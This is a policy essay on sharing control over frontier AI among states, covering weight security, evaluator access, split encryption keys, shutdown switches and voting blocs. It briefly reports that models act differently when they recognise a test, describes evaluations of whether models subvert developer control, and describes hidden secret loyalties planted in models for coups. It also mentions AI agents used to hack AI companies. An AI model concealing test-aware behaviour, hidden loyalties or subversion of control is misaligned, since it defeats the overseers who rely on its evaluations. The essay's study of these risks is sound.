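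The nuclear record supports fairly well the claim that technology leaks as more organisations hold it. It gives much less reason to fear that giving more people a vote would cause leaks. Most of the officials who decided nuclear policy could not have drawn a bomb or a centrifuge, so they had no design to give away. A minister who received a full technical briefing before each vote would be more of a risk.

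### How well companies guard the weights

Every additional copy of the weights needs protection, and it is doubtful whether the companies can protect the copies they already have. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sets out five levels of security. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 5 is meant for developers that are top-priority targets of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn level 5 into a detailed standard for data centres. It assumes attackers with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

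Outside estimates put the leading companies well below it. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates them at about level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, guesses that most are between levels 2 and 3 and that a few have started on level 4. Companies do not publish their levels, so these are informed guesses.

But their public commitments fit the guesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic security standard that covered organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard that would protect against theft by states. Google DeepMind's framework went up to about level 4 for its most dangerous category of model, but AI Lab Watch,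 which tracks such commitments, complained that these levels were only recommendations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. This is mildly reassuring, because weights are very large files and a company has a good chance of noticing when a criminal tries to copy them. But an intelligence service that succeeded would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

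Other secrets have been easier to reach. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI employees' accounts, and from there into the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI says the repository contains no model weights or critical details of its models. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The same month, AI agents belonging to the start-up Cathedral took less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's business systems through flaws in other companies' software. They reached salary data and internal messages but no weights or source code, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

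Hacktron and Cathedral were testing security, and no court has yet decided the engineer's case. But each of these episodes began at a company that already controls frontier AI, and none involved a new partner. A hostile state looking for weights would probably start with the developers, however large the council that votes on releases. A second country that stored its own copy would give that state another target, and would need a level of security that the richest AI companies have apparently not reached. The leak premise is therefore strongest as an objection to sharing weights.

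### How long a secret lasts

Most secrets about frontier AI expire fairly soon, because other developers catch up. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models take four to seven months to do so. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates the American lead over China at about seven months. This last figure compares two countries, and China's best models may not be open-weight.

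A leak can only cost whatever is left of the lead. Suppose that a capability would become generally available after six months anyway, and that each holder again has an illustrative 1% chance of leaking it per year. Write λ for the group's expected number of leaks per year, which is roughly np, and L for the length of the lead in years. The secret then lasts, on average,

(1 − e^(−λL)) / λ

Secrecy lasts an average of 5.9 months of the six-month lead with 10 holders, 5.4 months with 40, and 4.2 months with 150. Going from 10 holders to 150 therefore shortens secrecy by about seven weeks on average, but raises the chance of a leak before the lead runs out from 5% to 53%.

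Seven weeks can help defenders a good deal. Transformer argues that even a short lead gives the American government and companies time to strengthen their defences. Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first two months, and the slow part is now checking and patching them. But defenders can use a head start only if they have access, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools. With 100,000 holders, each with a 1% annual chance of a leak, the formula predicts the first leak after about nine hours. At that scale, Anthropic would have to rely on safeguards within the model to prevent misuse. In June it said that it did not have good enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did.

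Measures against distillation may lengthen the lag, if copying partly explains why rivals catch up so quickly. The lag would also grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights. Comparisons based on a few tests may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Moonshot, for example, says its open-weight Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch, but concedes that it trails the best closed models overall.

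A few months of secrecy also helps less against some dangers than others. A software company can patch a flaw in days or weeks, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop than open models now take to catch up with closed ones. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, keeping its weights secret for half a year would postpone the danger, but hospitals would probably still be unprepared when an open model matched it.

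## Taking part in decisions without receiving the technology

If leaks come mainly from copies of a technology and from the people who work on it, giving a state a vote but no access to either should add little to the danger. Some plans for international control depend on giving states a say without giving them the technology. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single secure facility that would do all the world's advanced AI research, while its member states ban such work everywhere else. They concede that including more countries may make the facility less secure, so they would invite every state to join the ban but admit few people to the research, and would vet results before showing them even to scientists from member countries. This leaves open how a government that sees none of the research could judge whether it was safe.

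### What a voter needs to know

A government voting on a release needs to know what the model did in tests, how far to trust those tests, how well the safeguards hold, and what would happen if the vote went the other way. The developer can inform the government on each point while withholding the material that would most help a thief.

| What the voter needs | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|
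| Test results: which dangerous tasks the model completed, and how often | the tasks themselves and the model's answers, such as a working exploit |
| Confidence in the tests: who ran them, for how long, on which version, and what they could not check | training code, and the techniques for drawing out hidden abilities |
| Safeguards: how often attackers got past them, and how much effort it took | the prompts that worked |
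| Alternatives: whether other models can do the same, and what a delay or a restricted release would cost | the weights, and most commercial plans |

The last row covers the central issue in the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5. US officials could have considered GPT-5.5's similar abilities without reading any of the code in the jailbreak demonstration.

Withholding the details makes a result harder to check. A government that learns only that a model completed three of ten attack exercises can't tell whether the exercises were difficult or the testers gave up early, so someone it trusts has to see the details.

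### Thurnherr's three tiers

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models and research their risks, and the institutes have formed an international network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes should tell the others. She asks whether a piece of information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, she argues, the institutes should share it. If the answer is clearly yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still tell a trusted ally. They should decide doubtful cases individually.

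- "No brainers" include lessons about running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software such as Britain's Inspect platform.
- The "gray area" includes unfinished safety research, forecasts of future capabilities, detailed testing methods, and test results for models that are already public. Detailed methods are awkward to share because a technique for drawing out a dangerous ability would work for a criminal too.
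- "High trust" information includes reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, access to unreleased models, model weights, private datasets, and the results of pre-release tests if the institutes share them before the release.

A vote on release requires the last of these. If governments followed the scheme exactly, most of them would see the test results only after the model's release.

But Thurnherr was writing about a network whose members have no vote. Her main worries about sharing early results are that companies would stop trusting the institutes and that competitors or rival states would gain an advantage. Both would do real harm, though much less than losing the weights would. She expects the companies' goodwill to matter less if governments gain the power to compel disclosure. She also wants later work to divide her categories more finely. Dividing them by level of detail would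 help here, because a one-page finding that a model crossed an agreed danger threshold reveals far less than the full test record.

In 2024 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared results of this kind with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Britain and the United States are unusually close allies, however, so the example is weak evidence of how sharing would work in a council of a hundred states.

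### Testing a model from outside

A state's own experts can question a model over the internet while the company keeps the weights and the power to cut off access, an arrangement that is already routine.

Testers who never receive a model's weights can still obtain dangerous capabilities through its answers. A tester using a model with its safeguards switched off may obtain a working exploit, and the answers can also be used to train another model, a technique called distillation. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, considered a public-private body that would spread access to frontier models, and warned that the potential for harmful uses might limit how widely it could do so. Testing can also expose the testers' own sensitive information. If Estonia wanted to know whether a model could attack its power grid, its testers might have to describe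 the grid to an American company.

Outside testing also misses many problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally, before anyone has proposed a release. Others depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every running copy of the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its joint work with OpenAI, which found this behaviour.

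### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The evaluators can see far more than an outside tester. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

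Letting a few evaluators see the material on the company's premises and equipment, while everyone else reads a report, protects fairly well against leaks. But an evaluator who has studied the training code will remember some of it and could pass it on, as Klaus Fuchs did with atomic bomb secrets from Los Alamos. That risk depends on who the evaluators are, not on how many governments read their conclusions.

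The weakness of this approach is in the terms of access, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out for a six-week project. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on every request for further access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

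According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. None of the evaluators can read the staff's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

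Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

Embedded evaluation exists, but in a weaker form than the companies promised. The published terms give foreign governments no right to send an evaluator or read an unredacted report. An international council could adapt the arrangement with OpenAI's board by having a small committee with security clearance read everything and report its findings to the voting states.

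### Confirming a fact without seeing the data

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. They may need to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead without learning how the warhead works. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists developed a prototype device to do this. It measured the radiation from a sealed container, kept the measurements hidden, and showed the inspector only a green or red light. Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to acquire them, so it could take part only if the warhead's design stayed secret.

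An AI company could commit itself to its test records before anyone inspects them. Suppose it has 10,000 records. It mixes a random number into each one, computes a short digital fingerprint of the result, and gives the fingerprints to the inspector. The random number keeps anyone from recovering a record's contents from its fingerprint, and any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint. The inspector then picks 100 records (1%) at random and checks them against the model. If 3% of all the records misreport what the model did, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 95%. A fingerprint of the weights would also let the inspector confirm that the company is releasing the model that the evaluators tested.

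The sampled records and the finding can still leak. A bigger limitation is that the method checks only what the company chose to record. It can't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody tested for, and an inspector's confirmation of a result doesn't make up for a poor test.

Such fingerprints are common in computing. Cryptographers can also prove that a hidden model gave a particular answer without revealing anything else about it, but producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Checks on training runs in other countries are less developed. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a US government project to build AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas) include a separate effort to develop verification technology, possibly with controls built into the chips.

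### Split keys and shared switches

A laboratory can also encrypt the weights, and the member states can divide the key among themselves by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, with each state holding one point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two states can compute the key, but a single state learns nothing about it. A polynomial curve of degree five takes six points to determine, so if nine states each held a point on such a curve, any six could recover the key.

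Splitting the key among states makes a leak of the weights much less likely than giving each state a copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine states has an independent 10% chance of losing what it holds. If each holds a full copy of the weights, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 61%. If each holds one share of the key, a thief needs six shares, and the chance that at least six are lost is about 1 in 16,000.

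The protection is good for a stored model but weaker for one in use. The chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, and whoever controls the data centre might copy them then. Some chips keep data encrypted in memory, but researchers have broken several protections of this type. Any four of the nine could also lock everyone out by withholding or losing their shares. Key splitting is an established technique, though no governments are known to share a frontier model this way.

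A shutdown switch requires even less trust with technology. Its holder can stop a data centre without having the weights, the code or any knowledge of how to build a model, so there is almost nothing to leak except the switch itself. However, a hacker who stole the switch could cause a harmful shutdown, and the country that hosts the data centre could disconnect the switch. To prevent disconnection from disabling the control, the chips could be designed to run only with a new digital permit from the members each week. Disconnecting the switch would then stop the chips. But the members would have to vote every week to let the system continue, which would give them the power to authorise its operation as well as to stop it.

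No government is publicly known to have such a switch for a frontier data centre in another country. Even at home, the US government stopped two models in June 2026 by sending the company a letter.

### Who could pass and block decisions under Forethought's plan

Forethought's January 2026 research note combines votes, keys and switches in one design. Its model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that began in 1964. The nine founders of the proposed body would be the United States, four close intelligence allies, and four countries that the chip industry depends on.

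Forethought ties votes to ownership. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack the members. The remaining 23% would be for sale to companies and other countries, but companies would get no votes.

Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or setting its basic aims, need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Other decisions need a simple majority. The table assumes every share carries a vote and the eight smaller founders hold equal numbers of shares.

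| Who votes in favour | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | passes | fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61% | 6 | passes | fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | passes | passes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | 1 | passes | fails |
| Everyone except four smaller founders | 92.5% | 5 | passes | fails |
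| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | fails | fails |

The United States can block any decision and can pass ordinary business alone. The founders together hold a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds of the vote needed to approve a release. They could therefore approve one even if every other country voted against it, but not if any founder also voted against it.

The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits the requirement for six founders. Without it, the United States could overrule all eight partners with about 15 points from other countries. If companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points for sale, and the thresholds counted only shares that carry votes, the American 52% would be two thirds of the total, and the United States could release a model's weights by itself. The omission is presumably an oversight, since Forethought describes the note as closer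 to work in progress than its usual publications.

The keys and switches are there in case the United States ignores the votes. Forethought gives the example of the United States seizing the data centres once the project has built AGI. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, the leaders of every founding state would have access to shutdown switches, and the weights would stay encrypted unless six founders agreed to unlock them. The other founders could then do more than protest, as long as the weights were not already running in an American data centre whose switch no longer worked.

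The locks do not quite match the voting rules, because six of the eight smaller founders could unlock the weights after the United States had voted against it. This is easy enough to fix in principle. The project could split the key into two parts that are useless on their own, give one to the United States, and divide the other among the eight smaller founders so that any five of them could rebuild that part.

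Forethought includes the encryption plan only "if technically feasible". If it is feasible, the design would give eight states real power over a technology that none of them could run alone. Excluded states would get very little, and none of them would hold a key or a switch. Countries in good standing would share half of their 10% equally and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified and these shares carried votes, Portugal would have about 0.03%. India would have about 0.9% and would still need to buy in to join the governing board, which is limited to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

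### What Intelsat's members controlled

Most of Intelsat's early members had never built a satellite. Comsat, an American company created by Congress, held 61% of the votes at the start and managed the system. West European members held 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%. For important decisions, the votes in favour had to exceed Comsat's own by 12.5 points. The three non-European partners did not have enough votes to make up that margin, so the Europeans could block a decision if they voted together.

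These decisions covered what type of satellite to use, what to charge for using it and who received contracts. Members also owned part of the satellites, and their telephone authorities generally ran the ground stations in their own countries. Comsat kept day-to-day control of the satellites, and the rockets were American. The permanent agreement of 1973 set up an assembly in which each government had one vote, capped any member's vote on the governing board at 40%, and provided for an international staff to take over from Comsat.

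So Intelsat's members had a say over a technology that most of them could not have built. Having a say was not completely separate from receiving the technology, since members also gained some rights to use inventions made under the organisation's contracts. Their task was also easier than that of a state voting on frontier AI. A telephone authority could judge a proposed charge from its own accounts and notice when a call failed, and it did not have to rely on Comsat to find out whether the satellite had hidden dangers.

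### Whether a vote without knowledge is hollow

Critics argue that a vote on releasing a model would be empty without access to the technology, because a minister who approved the release after reading the developer's summary would contribute only a signature. Even specialists find the evidence hard to verify. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that, without deeper access, governments might soon struggle to check companies' claims that they can keep their models under control. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the particular settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

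Defenders reply that people often vote on things they could not make themselves. Legislators regulate medicines without being chemists, and company directors approve accounts that others have audited. Both rely on experts they can choose, question and replace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something similar for AI, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Qualified third parties would test models, and a government agency could block or withdraw those that pose unacceptable risks, much as the US aviation regulator does with aircraft. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and fill the board itself with technical experts. They would receive reports at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Thirty small states could share a staff of such experts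 that each could hardly afford alone.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a hard test for this reply, because the investigators were about as well qualified as any council could hope for. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that two METR staff members and a researcher from another safety organisation were at first given two days at OpenAI, and eventually six. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, although in their report they rated the agents' judgement and reliability significantly below those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

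If a council had used that report to decide whether OpenAI could resume using the same agents, its members would not have known enough, even with honest experts. Legislators and directors can rely on experts partly because the law lets drug regulators and auditors demand the records they need. But OpenAI, the company under investigation, controlled what the experts could access.

But the council would have known how weak the evidence was, because the investigators disclosed it, and it could have refused permission until they had more time. Evaluators can't do that now. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled that outside auditors were haggling over small improvements in access during his last week. Altman had already publicly promised them continuing, employee-like access. If OpenAI had needed a council's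 consent to proceed, the auditors would have had much more bargaining power. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the related point that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about development.

This defence works better for the right to proceed than for the right to stop. Voters can withhold permission because of doubt alone, but to halt a running system they usually need some evidence against it, and the system keeps running while the experts investigate. Under OpenAI's present terms, Apollo's evaluators can't publish what an employee tells them unless the company formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, although they may disclose that the company declined to confirm it. The evaluators could therefore receive an engineer's warning and be unable to publish it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends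 a protected channel for staff who disagree about safety, with a representative to keep the objector anonymous. If such a channel led to the council, voters would hear of a danger sooner, and they could understand the warning without access to the weights.

A state with other motives could also gain bargaining power by insisting at every release that it had not seen enough. To prevent this, the council would have to agree in advance how much access its experts need before a vote, and hold both the developer and the voters to that standard.

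## Whether broad decision rights would empower authoritarian governments

The safety objection's fourth premise is that some governments would misuse a say over frontier AI. In a council open to every state, many of the votes would go to rulers who jail their critics and rig elections. They could vote in their own interest, study whatever the council shows its members, and claim access to the technology as a right of membership. Fast voting procedures and secure model weights don't fully address this concern, because a ruler can comply with both and still have harmful aims.

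### How many votes autocracies would hold

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The count uses data from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. In 35 of the autocracies, the rulers face no multiparty elections. The other 57 hold them, but the opposition doesn't have enough freedom to compete fairly. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies.

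The count includes places without a vote at the United Nations, such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, and omits 21 small UN members, most of them island states. Among UN members alone there are 87 autocracies and 85 democracies. The autocracies' share of the votes depends on who votes and how:

| Who votes | Autocracies' share |
|---|---|
| The nine founders in Forethought's plan, one vote each | 0% |
| The five permanent members of the Security Council | 40% |
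| All 193 UN members, one vote each | 45% |
| The United States and China | 50% |
| All countries, by population | 74% |

With one vote per state, the autocracies would be ten votes short of a majority and the democracies twelve short, so the 21 unrated states could decide a close vote. If a release needed a two-thirds majority, either camp could block it. If votes were weighted by population, the autocracies could pass even a two-thirds decision without any democracy's support. A council of the United States and China, which people who fear broad decision rights tend to prefer, would also give an autocracy half the votes and a veto.

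These figures are uncertain. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the UN could have from 80 to 100 autocracies, or 41% to 52% of its members. The population figure depends heavily on India. Our World in Data, using the same data, counts India's 1.4 billion people among those who have lost democratic rights, a judgement the Indian government rejects. If India counted as a democracy, the autocracies' share of the population would fall to about 57%.

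Autocracies also disagree with each other. V-Dem classifies both Russia and Ukraine as electoral autocracies, and they would be very unlikely to vote as a bloc. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, also autocracies by this measure, signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, while the United States did not.

### What a ruler could do with each right

A right to use an AI system adds to what a government can do to its people, while a right to block the system only keeps it from others, and from the government's own police too if the rule applies to everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a ministry employs 1,000 censors who each read 500 private messages a day. If the ministry votes against releasing a new AI model and wins, its censors will still read half a million messages a day. If it gets to run the model, and the model can read 100 million messages a day, the ministry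 can read 200 times as many.

Blocking can still do harm. A ruler might vote against a model because it helps people get around censorship, or refuse to approve any release until his security service gets an account, trading his right to block the model for access to it. Majority voting makes this harder, and the founding treaty could forbid the council from offering access in exchange for votes, although a private bargain between two governments would be hard to police.

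A council member could learn methods from detailed test reports. For example, a report on how well a model identifies anonymous writers would interest a secret police force, especially if it described the technique. The council could withhold the technique, but governments that want surveillance technology often have other sources that don't require a vote on frontier AI. According to an interview published by IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, China exports technology that other governments use to monitor their citizens.

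Letting authoritarian governments vote on an AI system's values is more dangerous than letting them vote on its release. In Forethought's plan, major decisions include "alignment targets", the basic aims and rules that developers train into a model. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same model about politics, whoever sets those rules can influence them all. *Illiberal Regimes and International Organizations* (Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues, 2024) reviews how authoritarian governments behave in international bodies, and describes a long-running argument that developing countries should put stability before political participation. Applied to AI, that argument could lead to a rule that models must not help anyone organise a protest. A treaty can prevent this by letting the council vote on whether a model is too dangerous to release, but giving it no power over the model's values.

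International rules may also make surveillance look legitimate. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, which would halt the development of superhuman AI, forbids anyone to keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many chips cost about half a million dollars. Governments would also have to check that researchers were not working on forbidden topics, partly by interviewing them. A police state could cite these duties to justify searching a newspaper's server room or questioning a scientist it disliked.

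Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such powers, and suggest narrow legal limits, transparency and control by several countries. Keeping authoritarian states off the council would not remove the danger, because it comes from the duty to enforce the treaty at home, which every member would have whether or not it had a vote.

### Votes in the Human Rights Council

The UN Human Rights Council provides two decades of evidence about what happens when authoritarian governments help supervise something that threatens them. The General Assembly elects its 47 members by regional quota, and DW's *UN Human Rights Council puts abusers in guardian role* notes that Africa and the Asia-Pacific have 13 seats each. Governments with poor human rights records regularly win some of these seats.

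*The Backsliding Bloc* (Meyerrose and Nooruddin, 2025) uses 22,911 votes that members cast on 488 resolutions between 2006 and 2023. It treats Australia, France, Britain and the United States as one pole and the established autocracies as the other. The four Western countries voted together more than 90% of the time. The autocracies, a much larger and more varied group, were almost as united.

"Backsliding" democracies, where elected leaders have weakened the courts, the press or other checks on their power, have increasingly sided with autocracies on contested resolutions that criticise a particular country. They have little reason to do so on general resolutions, such as one on safe drinking water. Meyerrose and Nooruddin think these leaders want to look democratic while weakening any institution that might criticise them next.

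In October 2022, Western governments asked only for a debate on a UN report about China's treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang, and lost by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Argentina, Brazil and India abstained. If all three had voted in favour, the motion would have passed by 20 to 19. Autocracies cast many of the votes against, but governments that V-Dem counted as democracies then or counts as democracies now could have changed the result.

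Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, says that members of the UN Human Rights Council that abuse human rights make it far harder to pass meaningful resolutions, particularly against influential countries. Inboden (2023), in *Defending the Global Human Rights System From Authoritarian Assault*, warns that authoritarian influence in the Council is growing rapidly. An AI council might have the same weakness. It could probably agree on a general limit for dangerous models more easily than on a finding that a Chinese laboratory had broken it.

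Still, autocracies have often lost. Meyerrose and Nooruddin record 47 resolutions on Syria, 17 on Belarus and 12 on Iran. In April 2022 the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Council by 93 votes to 24, and when Russia ran for a seat again the next year, it lost to Albania and Bulgaria. China, Cuba and Kuwait won seats in the same election, so the Assembly was not generally requiring members to be democracies. Freedom House says that human rights defenders still look to the Council for support, which they would have little reason to do if its authoritarian members controlled it.

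The voting rule matters as much as the membership. Cottiero and colleagues point out that consensus rules can protect an illiberal government even within a group of democracies, as the European Union found with Hungary and Poland. A single illiberal member with a veto could obstruct a small AI coalition more effectively than dozens of autocracies could obstruct a large council that decides by majority.

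Excluded autocracies can also form their own organisations. According to a review by Cottiero and colleagues, authoritarian regional organisations channel money to their members, share lists of wanted dissidents, and send friendly observers who approve rigged elections. These approvals seem to help the governments partly by contradicting serious observers, which makes it harder for the opposition to organise protests. A similar organisation for AI could run a testing agency that declared its members' surveillance systems safe. Two studies in the review link membership in such organisations to lower odds of becoming more democratic, though governments determined to resist reform may be more likely to join.

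### The cybercrime convention

The UN convention against cybercrime is a closer comparison, because the negotiators had to decide what governments may do with digital technology. Russia led the campaign for it. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on the convention. The United States and the European Union opposed the move.

The convention's final text helps governments obtain electronic evidence from one another about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries, such crimes include criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. Human rights groups and large technology companies warned that governments would use the convention to pursue dissidents and journalists abroad. Its safeguards leave much to national law.

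But the authoritarian states did not get everything they wanted. In the last session, in August 2024, Iran asked for a vote to delete a paragraph saying that the convention does not permit the suppression of human rights. The deletion was rejected, with 23 votes for, 102 against and 26 abstentions. Even if all 23 were autocracies, most of the world's autocracies did not support the deletion. Another provision lets a government refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote that December.

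Both sides can cite this history. Authoritarian governments started a negotiation that most Western democracies did not want, and gained broad powers to request evidence. But the democracies kept safeguards in the text because they took part and because disputed changes needed a two-thirds majority. The evidence-sharing rules also gave governments powers they could use, which a vote on whether to release a model would not necessarily do.

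### Coalitions of democracies and their rivals

One answer is to share power only among democracies. The Forethought plan, proposed by the philosopher William MacAskill, has nine founding countries, all of which V-Dem counts as democracies. Together they have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way for several countries to have a meaningful say over AGI.

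Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would improve its systems so quickly that it effectively became a world government. It gives three reasons to prefer a democratic coalition to a global democracy.

The most practical objection to broad decision rights is that the United States would have to give up a great deal of power to a global body, and might build AGI alone if others insisted on that. This is a reasonable prediction about American politics, but it has little to do with whether the other states would misuse their votes.

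A second argument is that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by 10⁸, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. But counting each tenfold increase equally has odd results. Replacing a dictator with a committee of a thousand would be worth three times as much as extending a say from the nine founding countries to the rest of the world, and some of the seven billion people left out might prefer a different measure.

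Finally, a global democracy might itself become authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of having a strong leader or the military in charge of their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. The gap is large, but the survey covered only domestic government, and people who want a strong leader at home may not want to be ruled by one from another country.

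In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should secure the supply of AI chips, keep them from adversaries for as long as possible, and use advanced AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer a wider group of countries a share in the benefits if they supported its aims. Scher and colleagues class the essay among plans to race ahead while slowing opponents.

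Both plans exclude China, the main rival, from the decisions. Forethought acknowledges that its coalition is less likely to include China than a UN-led project, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. Its plan encourages China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. But even if China bought every share on offer, it would have too few votes to block any decision. A government that sees AI as central to its security would probably find that unattractive.

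Rules that bind only democracies may also be short-lived. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. For this reason, they accept an authoritarian government at the centre of their agreement. An agreement enforced only in the United States and China would last longer, but some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement would therefore have to bind other states too, though most would have no seat on its council.

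The UN's proposals include all countries but give them much weaker rights. An advisory body appointed by the secretary-general reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Its recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries, but no agency with power over releases. An authoritarian government that joins such bodies gains a platform and perhaps some prestige, but it can't use its membership to block a model's release, let alone to run the model.

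### Power seized from inside

The countries and companies now in charge might also become authoritarian. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone trying to seize power normally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do most of these people's work, a small group would need fewer people to cooperate.

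The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. A company's executives or engineers might secretly make a model loyal to themselves, and keep that loyalty hidden while the government and the army came to depend on the model. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Among other safeguards, the paper recommends outside checks for hidden loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to powerful capabilities, so that none has them alone.

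Scher and colleagues reply similarly to people who fear that international control would help dictators. They argue that on the present course, one to ten people might end up controlling superhuman AI, with little public oversight.

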